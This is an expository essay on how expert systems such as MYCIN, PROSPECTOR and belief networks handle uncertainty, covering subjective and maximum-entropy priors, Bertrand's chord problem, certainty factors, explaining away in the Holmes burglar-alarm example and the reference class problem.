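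Suppose a physicist in 1985 thought there was a 2% chance that X was true. Over the next two years, laboratories found ceramics that superconduct at far higher temperatures than any previously known material. If the physicist considered this news five times as probable with X true as with X false, the estimate would have risen to about 9%.

In an expert system, s is the background knowledge of the people who supplied the numbers, and E is what the user types in. After three findings, the CHILD program for newborn babies gave a 76% probability of a blockage between the heart and the lungs. This is the probability for someone who has the expert's background knowledge and has heard only those three findings. If the doctor at the telephone knows more, for instance that the other hospital has mixed up two blood samples, 76% is no longer a reasonable probability for the doctor.

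The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a definition that helps here. Let pr(A) be the probability that some source gives to A. The source is an expert for a person if, for every value x:

P(A | pr(A) = x) = x

A person treats a source as an expert on A if, after learning only that the source gives A a probability of x, the person also gives A a probability of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a weather forecaster. A doctor can treat a program as an expert in the same sense, and can stop doing so after learning something that the program's questions don't cover.

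### Any coherent numbers, or only one set

People who regard probabilities as degrees of belief disagree about how much freedom people have in choosing them. De Finetti allows any coherent set of probabilities. He compares probability with logic. If Socrates is a tree and trees are snakes, then Socrates is a snake, but it isn't the logician's job to say whether Socrates is a tree. Similarly, people can use the rules of probability to work out what follows from their opinions, but they alone are responsible for those opinions. De Finetti regards counting past cases and treating the sides of a die alike as practical ways to form an opinion, each useful for some problems.

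Beliefs can be coherent and still absurd. A program that assigns a 99% probability of plague to every patient with a headache is coherent as long as it also assigns a 1% probability of no plague. Some subjectivists require that everything possible get a probability above zero, but this would only stop the program from assigning 100%.

Ramsey's better answer was to judge the habit behind the belief. If someone tends to conclude that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that person is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Frequency is then a standard for judging beliefs, though not the meaning of probability. De Finetti's followers can add that the plague program would score terribly under any rule that compares forecasts with outcomes, and that enough data would correct any belief short of certainty. But all these answers depend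 on outcomes, and there may be none when a new program is first used.

Edwin Jaynes and Cheeseman allow much less freedom. Jaynes, an American physicist, wanted the available information to determine the probability. Cheeseman agrees that probabilities are subjective in that they depend on what the believer knows, but holds that ideal believers with the same information should arrive at the same number. If two heart specialists knew exactly the same things and gave the baby's blockage 20% and 40%, de Finetti would see two opinions, whereas Cheeseman would say that at least one of them had made a mistake. In practice, no two specialists have seen the same patients or read the same books, so the difference between the two views seldom matters for people. It matters more for a program, because a builder can list all the information the program has.

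Symmetry is the simplest way to turn information into a probability. Each face of a normal die has a probability of 1/6. If somebody says that the die is loaded but not which face it favours, Cheeseman again gives each face 1/6, because the information doesn't distinguish between the faces. But unlike with the normal die, someone who knows the die is loaded expects to revise these probabilities after watching some throws.

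When the information is less symmetrical, Jaynes's rule is to maximise entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

entropy = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + …)

It is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. The rule is to choose, from all the sets of probabilities that fit what is known, the one with the greatest entropy. Suppose that a builder knows only that 30% of patients with a certain disease have a fever and 20% have a rash. Many sets of probabilities fit these two figures, including both of the following (with natural logarithms):

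| | Greatest entropy | Another set that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and rash | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Fever only | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Rash only | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 1.11 | 1.00 |

Entropy is greatest at 0.06, which is 0.30 × 0.20, so the rule makes the two findings independent among patients with the disease. This is why Cheeseman could defend the independence assumption of the early diagnostic programs as more than a convenience. Choosing 0.15 would assume a link between fever and rash for which the builder has no evidence. If the builder does know of a link, the builder adds it as a further condition, and the numbers change.

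The probabilities still depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Cheeseman discusses five unnamed "concepts" with a probability of 1/5 each. When one of them turns out to be two, all six get 1/6. He replies that this arbitrariness disappears once the items stand for real possibilities in the world, but it remains even with real diseases. In a list of hepatitis and four other diseases, hepatitis gets 1/5. If the list has hepatitis A, B, C, D and E as separate entries, hepatitis as a whole gets 5/9. To choose between the lists, a builder would have to know something about how common the diseases are. Cheeseman accepts that in practice background knowledge usually leads to unequal priors.

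### Bertrand's chord problem

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known test of such rules in 1889. Someone draws a line at random across a circle. What is the probability that the part inside the circle, the chord, is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If the radius is 1, the chord is longer whenever it passes within 1/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways of treating all cases alike:

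- If every distance between the chord and the centre, from 0 to 1, is equally probable, the answer is 1/2.
- If every angle that the chord spans at the centre, from 0° to 180°, is equally probable, the answer is 1/3, because the angle has to be more than 120°.
- If every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle is equally probable, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

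The information is the same each time, so at most one of these answers can be right for anyone who holds that the same information should give the same number. Jaynes argued in 1973 for 1/2, and Cheeseman follows him. The problem doesn't specify the circle's exact position or orientation, so shifting or turning it slightly should not change the answer. If someone throws long straws on a wide floor with a small circle drawn on it, only an even spread of the straws' distances from the circle's centre passes this test. If the midpoints of the chords they form were instead spread evenly over the circle, relatively few straws would pass close to its centre, and the same straws would form a different pattern in a circle drawn slightly to one side.

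This answer is convincing for straws, but someone who joins two random points on the rim is also drawing a chord at random, and will get a long one 1/3 of the time. Cheeseman says that the requirement comes from our understanding of the physical set-up. It is therefore information about how the lines are drawn, which the original problem doesn't contain. With that information, Jaynes's method does fix the probability, but Bertrand's wording alone allows more than one answer.

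Some problems have no symmetry that helps in assigning probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally probable, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. A distribution that treated lengths and areas alike would give zero probability to sides between 1/4 and 1/2 foot, because a length of at most 1/4 foot would have to be as probable as an area of at most 1/4 square foot, which is the same as a length of at most 1/2 foot. By the same reasoning, it would give zero probability to sides between 1/2 and about 0.7 foot, and so on.

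Cheeseman accepts that equal probabilities on one scale mean unequal ones on another. His example is a ship somewhere in the Atlantic. If nothing else is known, he gives every square mile the same probability, so the ship is more likely to be at a latitude where the ocean is wide. If the ship is then ordered to a particular latitude, but interference makes it impossible to hear which one, he gives every latitude the same probability. The ship is then less likely to be in a given square mile where the ocean is wide than in one where it is narrow. In both cases, some knowledge about the ship determines whether he assigns equal probabilities to areas or to latitudes.

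A builder who knows only that a tumour is at most 4 centimetres across faces a problem closer to that of the cube factory. Assigning equal probabilities to all diameters gives a 1/2 chance that the tumour is under 2 centimetres across, while assigning them to all volumes gives 1/8. A pathologist who knows how fast such tumours grow, or at what size patients usually notice them, could use this to prefer one scale or reject both. Without that knowledge, two builders can choose different scales and give their programs different priors, and the maximum-entropy rule doesn't determine which of them is wrong.

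## Certainty factors, and the answer given by belief networks

The frequency and personal views both let a builder put probabilities into a program, but they differ on where the numbers come from. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who developed MYCIN, took a third position in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine* (1975), concluding that the numbers their physicians gave them were not probabilities.

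Shortliffe and Buchanan reserved the word "probability" for frequencies, and they found too few recorded cases to calculate the probabilities MYCIN needed. Physicians could have estimated the missing figures, but findings interact, and a full account would have required an estimate for every interaction. Shortliffe and Buchanan judged this unmanageable, so they built another measure, the certainty factor, which needed only one number per rule.

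Henrion and colleagues show how many numbers a full probability model would need. If a patient can have any combination of n diseases, a complete set of priors takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. The probabilities of m yes-or-no findings, given each combination of diseases, take another 2ⁿ × (2ᵐ − 1). With ten diseases and 20 findings, the total is more than a billion. The early diagnostic programs would have needed only 209, because they treated findings as independent given the disease and allowed each patient exactly one disease. Critics called this approach "Idiot's Bayes". The one-disease restriction can be wrong, since a blood sample, for instance, can contain two organisms at once.

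The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who sat on Shortliffe's thesis committee, asked whether the new measure was meant to describe how expert physicians think or how they ought to think. Buchanan and Shortliffe recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they answered "neither". They wanted a program that made decisions as good as an expert's and that physicians could follow. Suppes also urged Shortliffe to relate the measure to ordinary probability theory, and the resulting definitions allowed others to find the measure's faults.

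### Measuring a change in belief

A certainty factor describes how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, not how strong the belief is afterwards. When evidence E raises the probability of hypothesis H, the measure of increased belief, MB, is the share of the remaining doubt that E removes:

MB = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

When E lowers the probability, the measure of increased disbelief, MD, is the share of the existing belief that E removes:

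MD = (P(H) − P(H | E)) / P(H)

For a single piece of evidence, one of the two measures is always zero. The certainty factor is the difference between them, CF = MB − MD. It ranges from −1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis, to 1, when the evidence proves it, and is 0 when the evidence makes no difference.

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 0.7 given the evidence. If the prior was 0.01, the certainty factor is 0.69 / 0.99, or 0.70. If the prior was 0.5, it is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40. If the prior was 0.9, the evidence has lowered the probability of the hypothesis, and the certainty factor is −0.20 / 0.90, or −0.22.

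In practice, a physician rated the strength of a MYCIN rule on a scale up to 10, and the builders divided by 10 to get the certainty factor. Nobody calculated it from a pair of probabilities. People easily mistook certainty factors for probabilities because a certainty factor is almost the same as the posterior when the prior is small, as the 0.70 in the first example shows. Buchanan and Shortliffe thought it reasonable to assume small priors for the identity of an organism, since there are many candidates. But MYCIN used the same measure for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

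### The streptococcus dispute

One of MYCIN's rules gives 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism is a streptococcus if it is gram-positive (it holds the laboratory dye), is round and grows in chains. Shortliffe and Buchanan found that an expert might well accept 0.7 as the probability of streptococcus given these three observations, but was uneasy that the probability of it not being streptococcus must then be 0.3. The observations were evidence for streptococcus, and the expert did not see how they could also be evidence against it, even to degree 0.3.

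Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that a program should weigh the evidence for a hypothesis separately from the evidence against it. Their measure removes the awkward 0.3, because evidence that gives a hypothesis a certainty factor of 0.7 by definition gives its denial −0.7. Evidence for either one therefore always counts against the other.

Cheeseman replies that the puzzle arises only because the prior is missing. If 1% of infections are due to streptococcus, the observations raise the probability that streptococcus is the cause from 0.01 to 0.7, and lower the probability that it isn't from 0.99 to 0.3. Observations that change the probabilities this much are strong evidence for streptococcus, and nobody has to treat the remaining 0.3 as evidence against it. The odds have risen from 1:99 to 7:3, which by Bayes's theorem takes a likelihood ratio of 231.

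Cheeseman's reply answers the streptococcus case as an objection to probability, but it doesn't establish that the expert's 0.7 was a probability. Someone who rates a rule at 7 out of 10 may mean that seven in ten such organisms are streptococci, or only that the observations point fairly strongly to streptococci. Shortliffe and Buchanan were right to want a measure of the evidence itself, because a posterior of 0.7 doesn't show whether the evidence raised or lowered the probability. But the likelihood ratio already measured this, and it works with any prior.

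### A burglar alarm, in rules

MYCIN needed ways to combine its rules, since several often bear on the same organism. If two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes a share of the doubt that the first has left:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

If the conclusion of one rule is the condition of another, the program multiplies the two certainty factors, provided the first is positive. If a rule has several conditions, the program uses the smallest of their certainty factors when they are joined by "and" and the largest when they are joined by "or".

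Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, tries these rules on a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr. Watson, a neighbour and a practical joker, telephones to say that he can hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Holmes checks with another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, who is more reliable, and she has heard it too. A small rule-based program for Holmes contains three rules:

- If Watson calls, the alarm has sounded (0.5).
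- If Mrs. Gibbons calls, the alarm has sounded (0.9).
- If the alarm has sounded, there has been a burglary (0.99).

The two calls together give the alarm a certainty factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95, and multiplying by 0.99 gives burglary 0.94. So far the method does better than Idiot's Bayes would if it linked both calls directly to burglary. The calls are not independent given a burglary, because both depend on whether the alarm went off, and the rules represent this by putting the alarm between the calls and the burglary.

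Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and turns on the radio. Heckerman adds two rules, one from a newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and one from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). If the radio reports an earthquake, Holmes should worry less about burglars, since the earthquake would explain the alarm. But the new rules raise the certainty factor for the alarm from 0.95 to 0.997, and through the old rule the factor for burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99. If neither neighbour had called, the newscast alone would have given burglary a certainty factor of 0.94.

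Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary would not fix this, because the rule would apply whether or not anyone had heard the alarm. An earthquake is no evidence against a burglary when there is no alarm to explain. To get every case right, the builder would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and newscasts, which Shortliffe and Buchanan had set out to avoid.

The trouble comes from treating uncertain rules like logical ones. The logical rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet" holds however one learned that the lines are parallel and whatever else one knows. But the rule "if the alarm has sounded, there has been a burglary" has unstated exceptions, and learning about one of them changes how strongly the alarm suggests a burglary. Henrion and colleagues use the term "myth of modularity" for the belief that builders can add or remove uncertain rules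 one at a time.

The source of the evidence also matters when several rules support one conclusion. Heckerman takes an example from *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986), in which radio, television and newspapers report thousands of deaths after the Chernobyl disaster, but all three reports come from a single telephone interview. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the combining rule gives 0.94 for the three, whether they have three sources or one. The rule also pushes weak evidence towards certainty if there is enough of it, so that ten rules at 0.3 give 0.97.

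### Likelihood ratios in disguise

Heckerman proved that certainty factors are compatible with probability theory if one interprets them in a particular way. If λ is the likelihood ratio, his formula for evidence that supports the hypothesis is:

CF = (λ − 1) / λ, or equivalently 1 − CF = 1 / λ

For evidence against it, CF = λ − 1. MYCIN's rule for combining supporting evidence then follows from Bayes's theorem. With two independent pieces of evidence, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the quantities 1 − CF multiply too:

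1 − CF = (1 − CF₁) × (1 − CF₂)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂, as before. On this reading, Watson's call has a likelihood ratio of 2 and Mrs. Gibbons's has one of 10. Their product is 20, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.95.

A change that MYCIN's builders made for practical reasons turns out to agree with this reading. The program originally added up the evidence for a hypothesis, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and then a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything up to 0.2, so one rule could cancel all the others. In about 1977, Bill van Melle changed the formula for certainty factors of opposite sign to:

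CF = (CF₁ + CF₂) / (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs)

The same case now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result. A certainty factor of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and −0.8 corresponds to 0.2. Their product is 200, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.995.

Heckerman's reading is not, however, the original definition in other words. The two can give very different numbers for the same evidence, as they do when the posterior is 0.7:

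| Prior | CF as first defined | Likelihood ratio | CF on Heckerman's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 231 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | −0.22 | 0.26 | −0.74 |

On Heckerman's reading, a certainty factor of 0.7 for the streptococcus rule means a likelihood ratio of only 3.3, which would raise a prior of 1% to about 3%. Under the original definition, the same factor would raise that prior to about 70%. A physician who rates the rule at 7 out of 10 has not said which of these is right, so a builder can't turn MYCIN's rules into probabilities just by applying a formula.

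The original definition also requires independence. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, first published in 1976, derived much of MYCIN's method from probability theory, but only by assuming that pieces of evidence are independent both in the whole population and among patients with the disease. These assumptions greatly restrict the numbers an expert can give. Suppose the prior is 1/11 and the first piece of evidence has an MB of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8/11, eight times the prior. Under Adams's assumptions, a second piece with the same MB would multiply it by eight again, to 64/11, which is impossible. The second MB has to be below 0.04, and MYCIN did not warn experts about such limits.

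Heckerman's reading needs two other assumptions. The formula for two rules with the same conclusion requires the pieces of evidence to be independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The formula for chains requires the first link to be irrelevant to the last once the middle one is known. In Holmes's case, the second assumption wrongly implies that an earthquake is irrelevant to a burglary once Holmes knows the alarm has sounded.

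The first assumption almost never holds when there are more than two possible diseases, even if the findings are independent within each disease. Suppose that a patient has disease A, B or C, and that B and C are equally common. Two findings each occur in 90% of patients with B and 10% of patients with C, independently within each disease. Each finding therefore occurs in half of the patients who don't have A. If the findings were independent in this group, a quarter of the group would have both. The true share is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2, or 41%, because a patient with one finding probably has B, and so probably has the other finding too. Shortliffe and Buchanan designed certainty factors to avoid the assumptions of idiot's Bayes, but certainty factors make stronger assumptions, because idiot's Bayes needs independence only within each disease.

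### Why MYCIN worked anyway

A program that ranks diseases by certainty factor can put them in the wrong order. In an example from Adams, the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75. MYCIN in effect treated all infections as equally common before considering the evidence. Henrion and colleagues object that physicians usually have at least a rough idea of how common diseases are, and that this can matter a great deal. For example, mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph-node biopsy, but mononucleosis is fairly common and Hodgkin's disease is rare.

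Despite all this, MYCIN made very good decisions. Adams suggests that the flaws in its method did little harm because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and doubts that the method would do as well in many other fields. MYCIN also didn't have to find the single best diagnosis, because the drugs it recommended were meant to cover all the leading candidates, so the order among them mattered less. Buchanan and Shortliffe accept that there would have been reason to doubt the program's choices if it had needed one best diagnosis.

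MYCIN's certainty factors also reflected more than changes in belief. The rule for burn patients favours *Pseudomonas* and leaves out several other organisms that can infect burns. The builders gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low number could also reflect the writer's doubts about a rule. According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, 0.2 might mean that the evidence raises the probability by a fairly definite 20%, or that the writer was only 20% sure of any connection.

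Mixing probability with danger may well have helped MYCIN choose safe treatments, but it makes the certainty factors hard to check. An auditor could count from patient records how many burn infections were due to *Pseudomonas*, but the count would not show whether the certainty factor was too high, because the factor also reflects the infection's danger. A system builder who keeps the probability of an infection separate from the harm it would do can check the probability against records and change the treatment if a better drug appears.

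Shortliffe considered a repair in January 1976, when he described five alternative versions of the model in an internal memo and argued for careful consideration of one that would have added prior probabilities. The group never built it, partly for lack of time and partly because the program was performing so well. Some members also preferred a method with one number per rule to a sounder one that required experts to give two or more.

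Some critics of certainty factors did not want to return to probability. Doyle (1983) proposed replacing certainty factors with assumptions that a program makes for stated reasons, and MYCIN's builders became interested in belief functions, which can leave part of the total support uncommitted.

### PROSPECTOR and numbers that conflict

Other builders of expert systems kept using probability. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) describes a method for drawing conclusions from personal probabilities. PROSPECTOR, a program that advised geologists on where to look for minerals, used this method. Like Shortliffe and Buchanan, Duda and his colleagues lacked adequate statistical samples, but unlike them, they were willing to call an expert's judgement a probability. Their difficulty was that a collection of such judgements is usually inconsistent.

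Suppose that a geologist gives the following probabilities for a copper deposit and a certain altered rock:

- The altered rock is present at 20% of sites.
- There is a deposit at 10% of sites.
- There is a deposit at 60% of the sites with the altered rock.
- There is a deposit at 5% of the sites without it.

Each of these figures sounds reasonable, but the first, third and fourth together imply that 16% of sites have a deposit (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05), not 10%. The conflict matters when the user isn't sure about the rock. If the user thinks the rock is 20% likely to be there, which is the figure the program started with, the probability of a deposit should stay at 10%. A program that averages the third and fourth figures, weighted by the user's 20%, would raise it to 16% even though the user had given it no new information.

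PROSPECTOR avoids this by fixing three points. In the example, the probability of a deposit is 5% if the rock is certainly absent, 10% if the rock's probability is still the original 20%, and 60% if the rock is certainly present. The program draws straight lines between these points. If a user gives the rock a 60% probability, which is halfway from 20% to 100%, the probability of a deposit is 35%, halfway from 10% to 60%. When there are several independent pieces of evidence, the program converts each result into a likelihood ratio and multiplies the ratios.

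The two lines make the program behave sensibly, but the geologist's four numbers still contradict one another, and Henrion and colleagues note that the method does not fully obey the rules of probability. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) compared PROSPECTOR's answers with those of an exact method in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, first presented in 1986. They generated 800 small problems at random, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and gave PROSPECTOR the true probabilities to rule out human misjudgement.

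In many of the problems, the evidence interacted in ways that PROSPECTOR could not represent. One finding might support the conclusion on its own but count against it when combined with the other. PROSPECTOR's answers to such problems were often wrong by more than 0.5, so Yadrick and colleagues set them aside as outside the program's scope. They solved each of the remaining 139 problems for 25 combinations of user answers. The average error was about 0.01 when the two pieces of evidence were independent and 0.02 when they were not.

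The average errors were low, but errors grew with the strength of the link between evidence and conclusion, so the program was most accurate when the evidence hardly mattered. In one realistic case, modelled on parts of PROSPECTOR's mineral networks, rare findings strongly suggested a rare conclusion, and the program made large errors for a wide range of user answers. Geologists look for this kind of finding, so the low average error is not very reassuring.

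### Belief networks

Belief networks address the complaint about too many numbers while still using probability. A belief network is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, usually drawn from causes to effects. Following the arrows from a node must never lead back to it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. The geneticist Sewall Wright used similar diagrams in 1921, and researchers in artificial intelligence adopted them in the 1980s.

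The saving comes from the arrows that the builder leaves out. Two statements A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B doesn't change the probability of A:

P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

In Holmes's case, no arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call. A burglary makes the call more probable only because it makes the alarm more probable, so once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning of a burglary doesn't change the probability that Watson will call.

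The probability of any complete description of the situation is the product of one entry from each table. With B for burglary, E for earthquake, A for alarm, N for newscast, W for Watson's call and G for Mrs. Gibbons's:

P(B, E, A, N, W, G) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(N | E) × P(W | A) × P(G | A)

Without independence assumptions, six yes-or-no variables require 2⁶ − 1, or 63, numbers. The network needs 12: one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the alarm, and two each for the newscast and the two calls. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. A network of thirty yes-or-no variables, each with at most three parents, needs no more than 240 numbers, while the full table needs more than a billion.

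The builder doesn't have to assume that a patient has only one disease, or that findings are independent within each disease. If fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together, the builder can represent this with an arrow between them or a shared cause. Heckerman adds that people find it much easier to say which things are irrelevant to each other than to estimate probabilities, so experts can draw the diagram before supplying the numbers.

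The numbers in the tables also can't conflict, as long as each is from 0 to 1 and the probabilities of a variable's possible values add up to 1 for each combination of its parents' values. The product of the tables is then coherent, because it adds up to 1 over all combinations of values. A variable with no outgoing arrows, such as Watson's call, appears only in its own table. For any values of the other variables, the probabilities of a call and of no call add up to 1, so summing over both removes that table from the product. Repeating this for the remaining variables, each time choosing one with no arrows to any other that remains, leaves a total of 1.

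PROSPECTOR's geologist would give this program three numbers: the frequency of the altered rock, and the probability of a deposit with and without it. The program would then calculate the overall probability of a deposit, 16%. If the geologist is sure that 10% is right, the builder learns that one of the other figures must change. If the arrow ran from deposit to rock instead, the builder would ask how common deposits are and how often the rock accompanies them. Either version is coherent, so the builder can ask for whichever numbers the geologist knows best. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, always had to run from evidence to hypothesis.

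### The alarm worked through

Leave out the neighbours and the radio for a moment. Suppose that on a given night the probability of a burglary is 0.01 and that of an earthquake is 0.02, and that neither affects the other. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both occur, 0.94 if there is only a burglary, 0.29 if there is only an earthquake, and 0.001 if there is neither. Each row of the following table multiplies the probability of one combination by the probability that the alarm then sounds:

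| | Probability | Alarm sounds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 0.0002 | 0.95 | 0.00019 |
| Burglary only | 0.0098 | 0.94 | 0.00921 |
| Earthquake only | 0.0198 | 0.29 | 0.00574 |
| Neither | 0.9702 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.01611 |

If the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary is the sum of the first two products divided by the total:

P(burglary | alarm) = (0.00019 + 0.00921) / 0.01611 = 0.58

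If Holmes then learns that there was an earthquake, only the first and third rows remain possible:

P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = 0.00019 / (0.00019 + 0.00574) = 0.03

News of the earthquake lowers the probability of burglary from 58% to 3%. If Holmes learns instead that there was no earthquake, the second and fourth rows remain, and the probability rises to 90%. Statisticians and computer scientists call the first effect explaining away. It follows from the table without a special rule. The network also gives the right answer in the case that the extra rule about earthquakes got wrong. When Holmes doesn't know whether the alarm has sounded, the first and third rows of the "Probability" column give 0.0002 / 0.02, so the probability of burglary is 1% with an earthquake, the same as without one.

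Two independent variables can therefore become dependent when a third is known, as burglary and earthquake do here. The neighbours' calls are dependent at first and become independent once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded. MYCIN's way of combining rules could not handle both patterns.

Heckerman gives a full set of tables for Holmes's story, with rarer burglaries and earthquakes and an alarm that goes off more often for no reason. His tables make the two calls 16 times as probable if there has been a burglary as if there has not. His interpretation of certainty factors converts this ratio to 0.94, the same result as the rules gave. But he sets the prior probability of a burglary at 1 in 10,000, so after both calls the probability is still only about 0.16%, and reading 0.94 as a probability would be badly wrong. When the radio reports an earthquake, the combined likelihood ratio drops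 to about 6 and the probability of a burglary to about 0.06%, whereas the rules raised the certainty factor to 0.99.

### What remains of the third position

Shortliffe and Buchanan had two main reasons for avoiding probability. First, they took probabilities to be frequencies and had too few cases to count. Someone who holds the personal view rejects that premise and can fill in a belief network's tables from an expert's judgement. Second, experts can't supply a number for every interrelationship. This was a good objection in 1975, when the practical alternative was Idiot's Bayes. A belief network largely removes it under either view of probability, because each table involves only a few variables. A frequentist can fill in the same tables from records, and needs far fewer cases than if the tables covered all the variables together.

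The group that built Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, tried other methods before returning to probability.

A network can still need too many numbers if one variable has many parents. An alarm with ten possible causes needs 1,024 entries, and no expert will have a separate opinion about each. Builders often assume that each cause has its own chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the other causes, which takes only one number per cause. For Holmes's alarm, this assumption gives a probability of 1 − 0.06 × 0.71, or about 0.96, that the alarm sounds when there is both a burglary and an earthquake, close to the 0.95 in the table. The assumption would be a poor one for two drugs that are dangerous only when taken together.

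A network is also harder to extend than Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted their rules to be. If Holmes discovers that power cuts also set off the alarm, the alarm's table grows from four entries to eight, and someone has to specify how a power cut combines with burglars and earthquakes, which takes more than adding a line to the program. The tables for the newscast and the calls don't change.

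## From population frequencies to belief about one case

The probabilities in a belief network may come from records of thousands of people, but a physician who consults the program wants to know about one patient. Von Mises denied that a single case has a probability. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he uses the example of life insurance. About 11 in 1,000 insured men of forty die within a year, but he calls it nonsense to say that a particular man of forty has a probability of 0.011 of dying. The same man also belongs to the class of all people of forty, women included, where the rate is different. For a subjectivist, the man does have a probability of dying within the year, because anyone can name the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays 1 euro if he does, and that price in euros is their probability.

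A program built strictly on von Mises's view would print the rate for a class of patients and leave the physician to decide what to believe about a particular patient. Most physicians would adopt the rate as their degree of belief, a step that philosophers call direct inference and that is harder to justify than it seems.

### Two sentences about birds

A knowledge base may hold both "the probability that a bird flies is 0.9" and "the probability that Tweety flies is 0.9", where Tweety is a particular bird. In *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, Halpern (1990) uses a different logic for each sentence. The first sentence is about a randomly chosen bird, and is true if 90% of birds fly. This logic cannot express doubt about Tweety, because he either flies or does not, so the probability can only be 1 or 0. For the second sentence, Halpern instead assigns probabilities to possible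 worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The probability that Tweety flies is 0.9 if the worlds in which he flies have a total probability of 0.9.

Suppose a program considers only two worlds possible. In the first, 90% of birds fly, including Tweety. In the second, 50% of birds fly, and Tweety does not. If the program gives the first world a probability of 0.7, it believes to degree 0.7 that Tweety flies, although the share of birds that fly is not 70% in either world. It also believes to degree 0.7 that 90% of birds fly. Halpern shows that one logic can express both frequencies and degrees of belief, which is what a program needs if it stores frequencies and reports beliefs.

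The rules of probability do not connect a population frequency to a belief about one case. A program can assign probability 1 to the claim that 90% of birds fly and probability 0.1 to the claim that the bird Tweety flies, and still be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interpretation of probability should supply the connection by explaining why more probable events mostly happen more often and why people who know the probabilities should be more confident of those events.

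### One patient in three groups

Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives an example in which 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, and 9% of heavy smokers do. Suppose Fred also runs regularly, and 4% of regular runners get heart disease. None of the three groups contains another, and nobody has figures for people who belong to all three. What is Fred's probability of heart disease?

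Fred's treatment can depend on the answer. Under British guidelines, doctors were to use a risk calculator and consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, if the risk of cardiovascular disease was 10% or more, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019). If Fred's doctor applied that threshold to these three rates, only the one for cholesterol would favour the drug.

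This is the reference class problem. More detailed records would help only up to a point. Each added detail shrinks the group, as it did with the million combinations of findings, and eventually only Fred is left.

### The narrowest class with adequate data

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are suitable statistics. Suppose that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that a patient called Eric has jaundice. By this rule, the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis should be 0.8, even if only 5% of all people have it. If Eric turns out to have a fever too, and almost everyone with both symptoms has hepatitis, the degree of belief rises to nearly 1.

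This works well in simple cases, but it needs some limit on what counts as a class. Suppose a class contains everyone who is either Eric or a jaundiced patient without hepatitis. It is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients, and almost nobody in it has hepatitis, so Eric's probability of hepatitis would drop to about 0. Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock both excluded classes defined with "or" in this way. But Bacchus and colleagues point out that such classes can be useful. In their example, 2% of babies from two populations combined have Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, and nobody has separate figures. A program that may not use the combined class has to ignore the 2% figure.

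Kyburg also used the figure for a broader class when it was more precise than the figure for the narrower class and did not conflict with it. If we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do, he would use the figure for birds to judge whether a particular magpie chirps.

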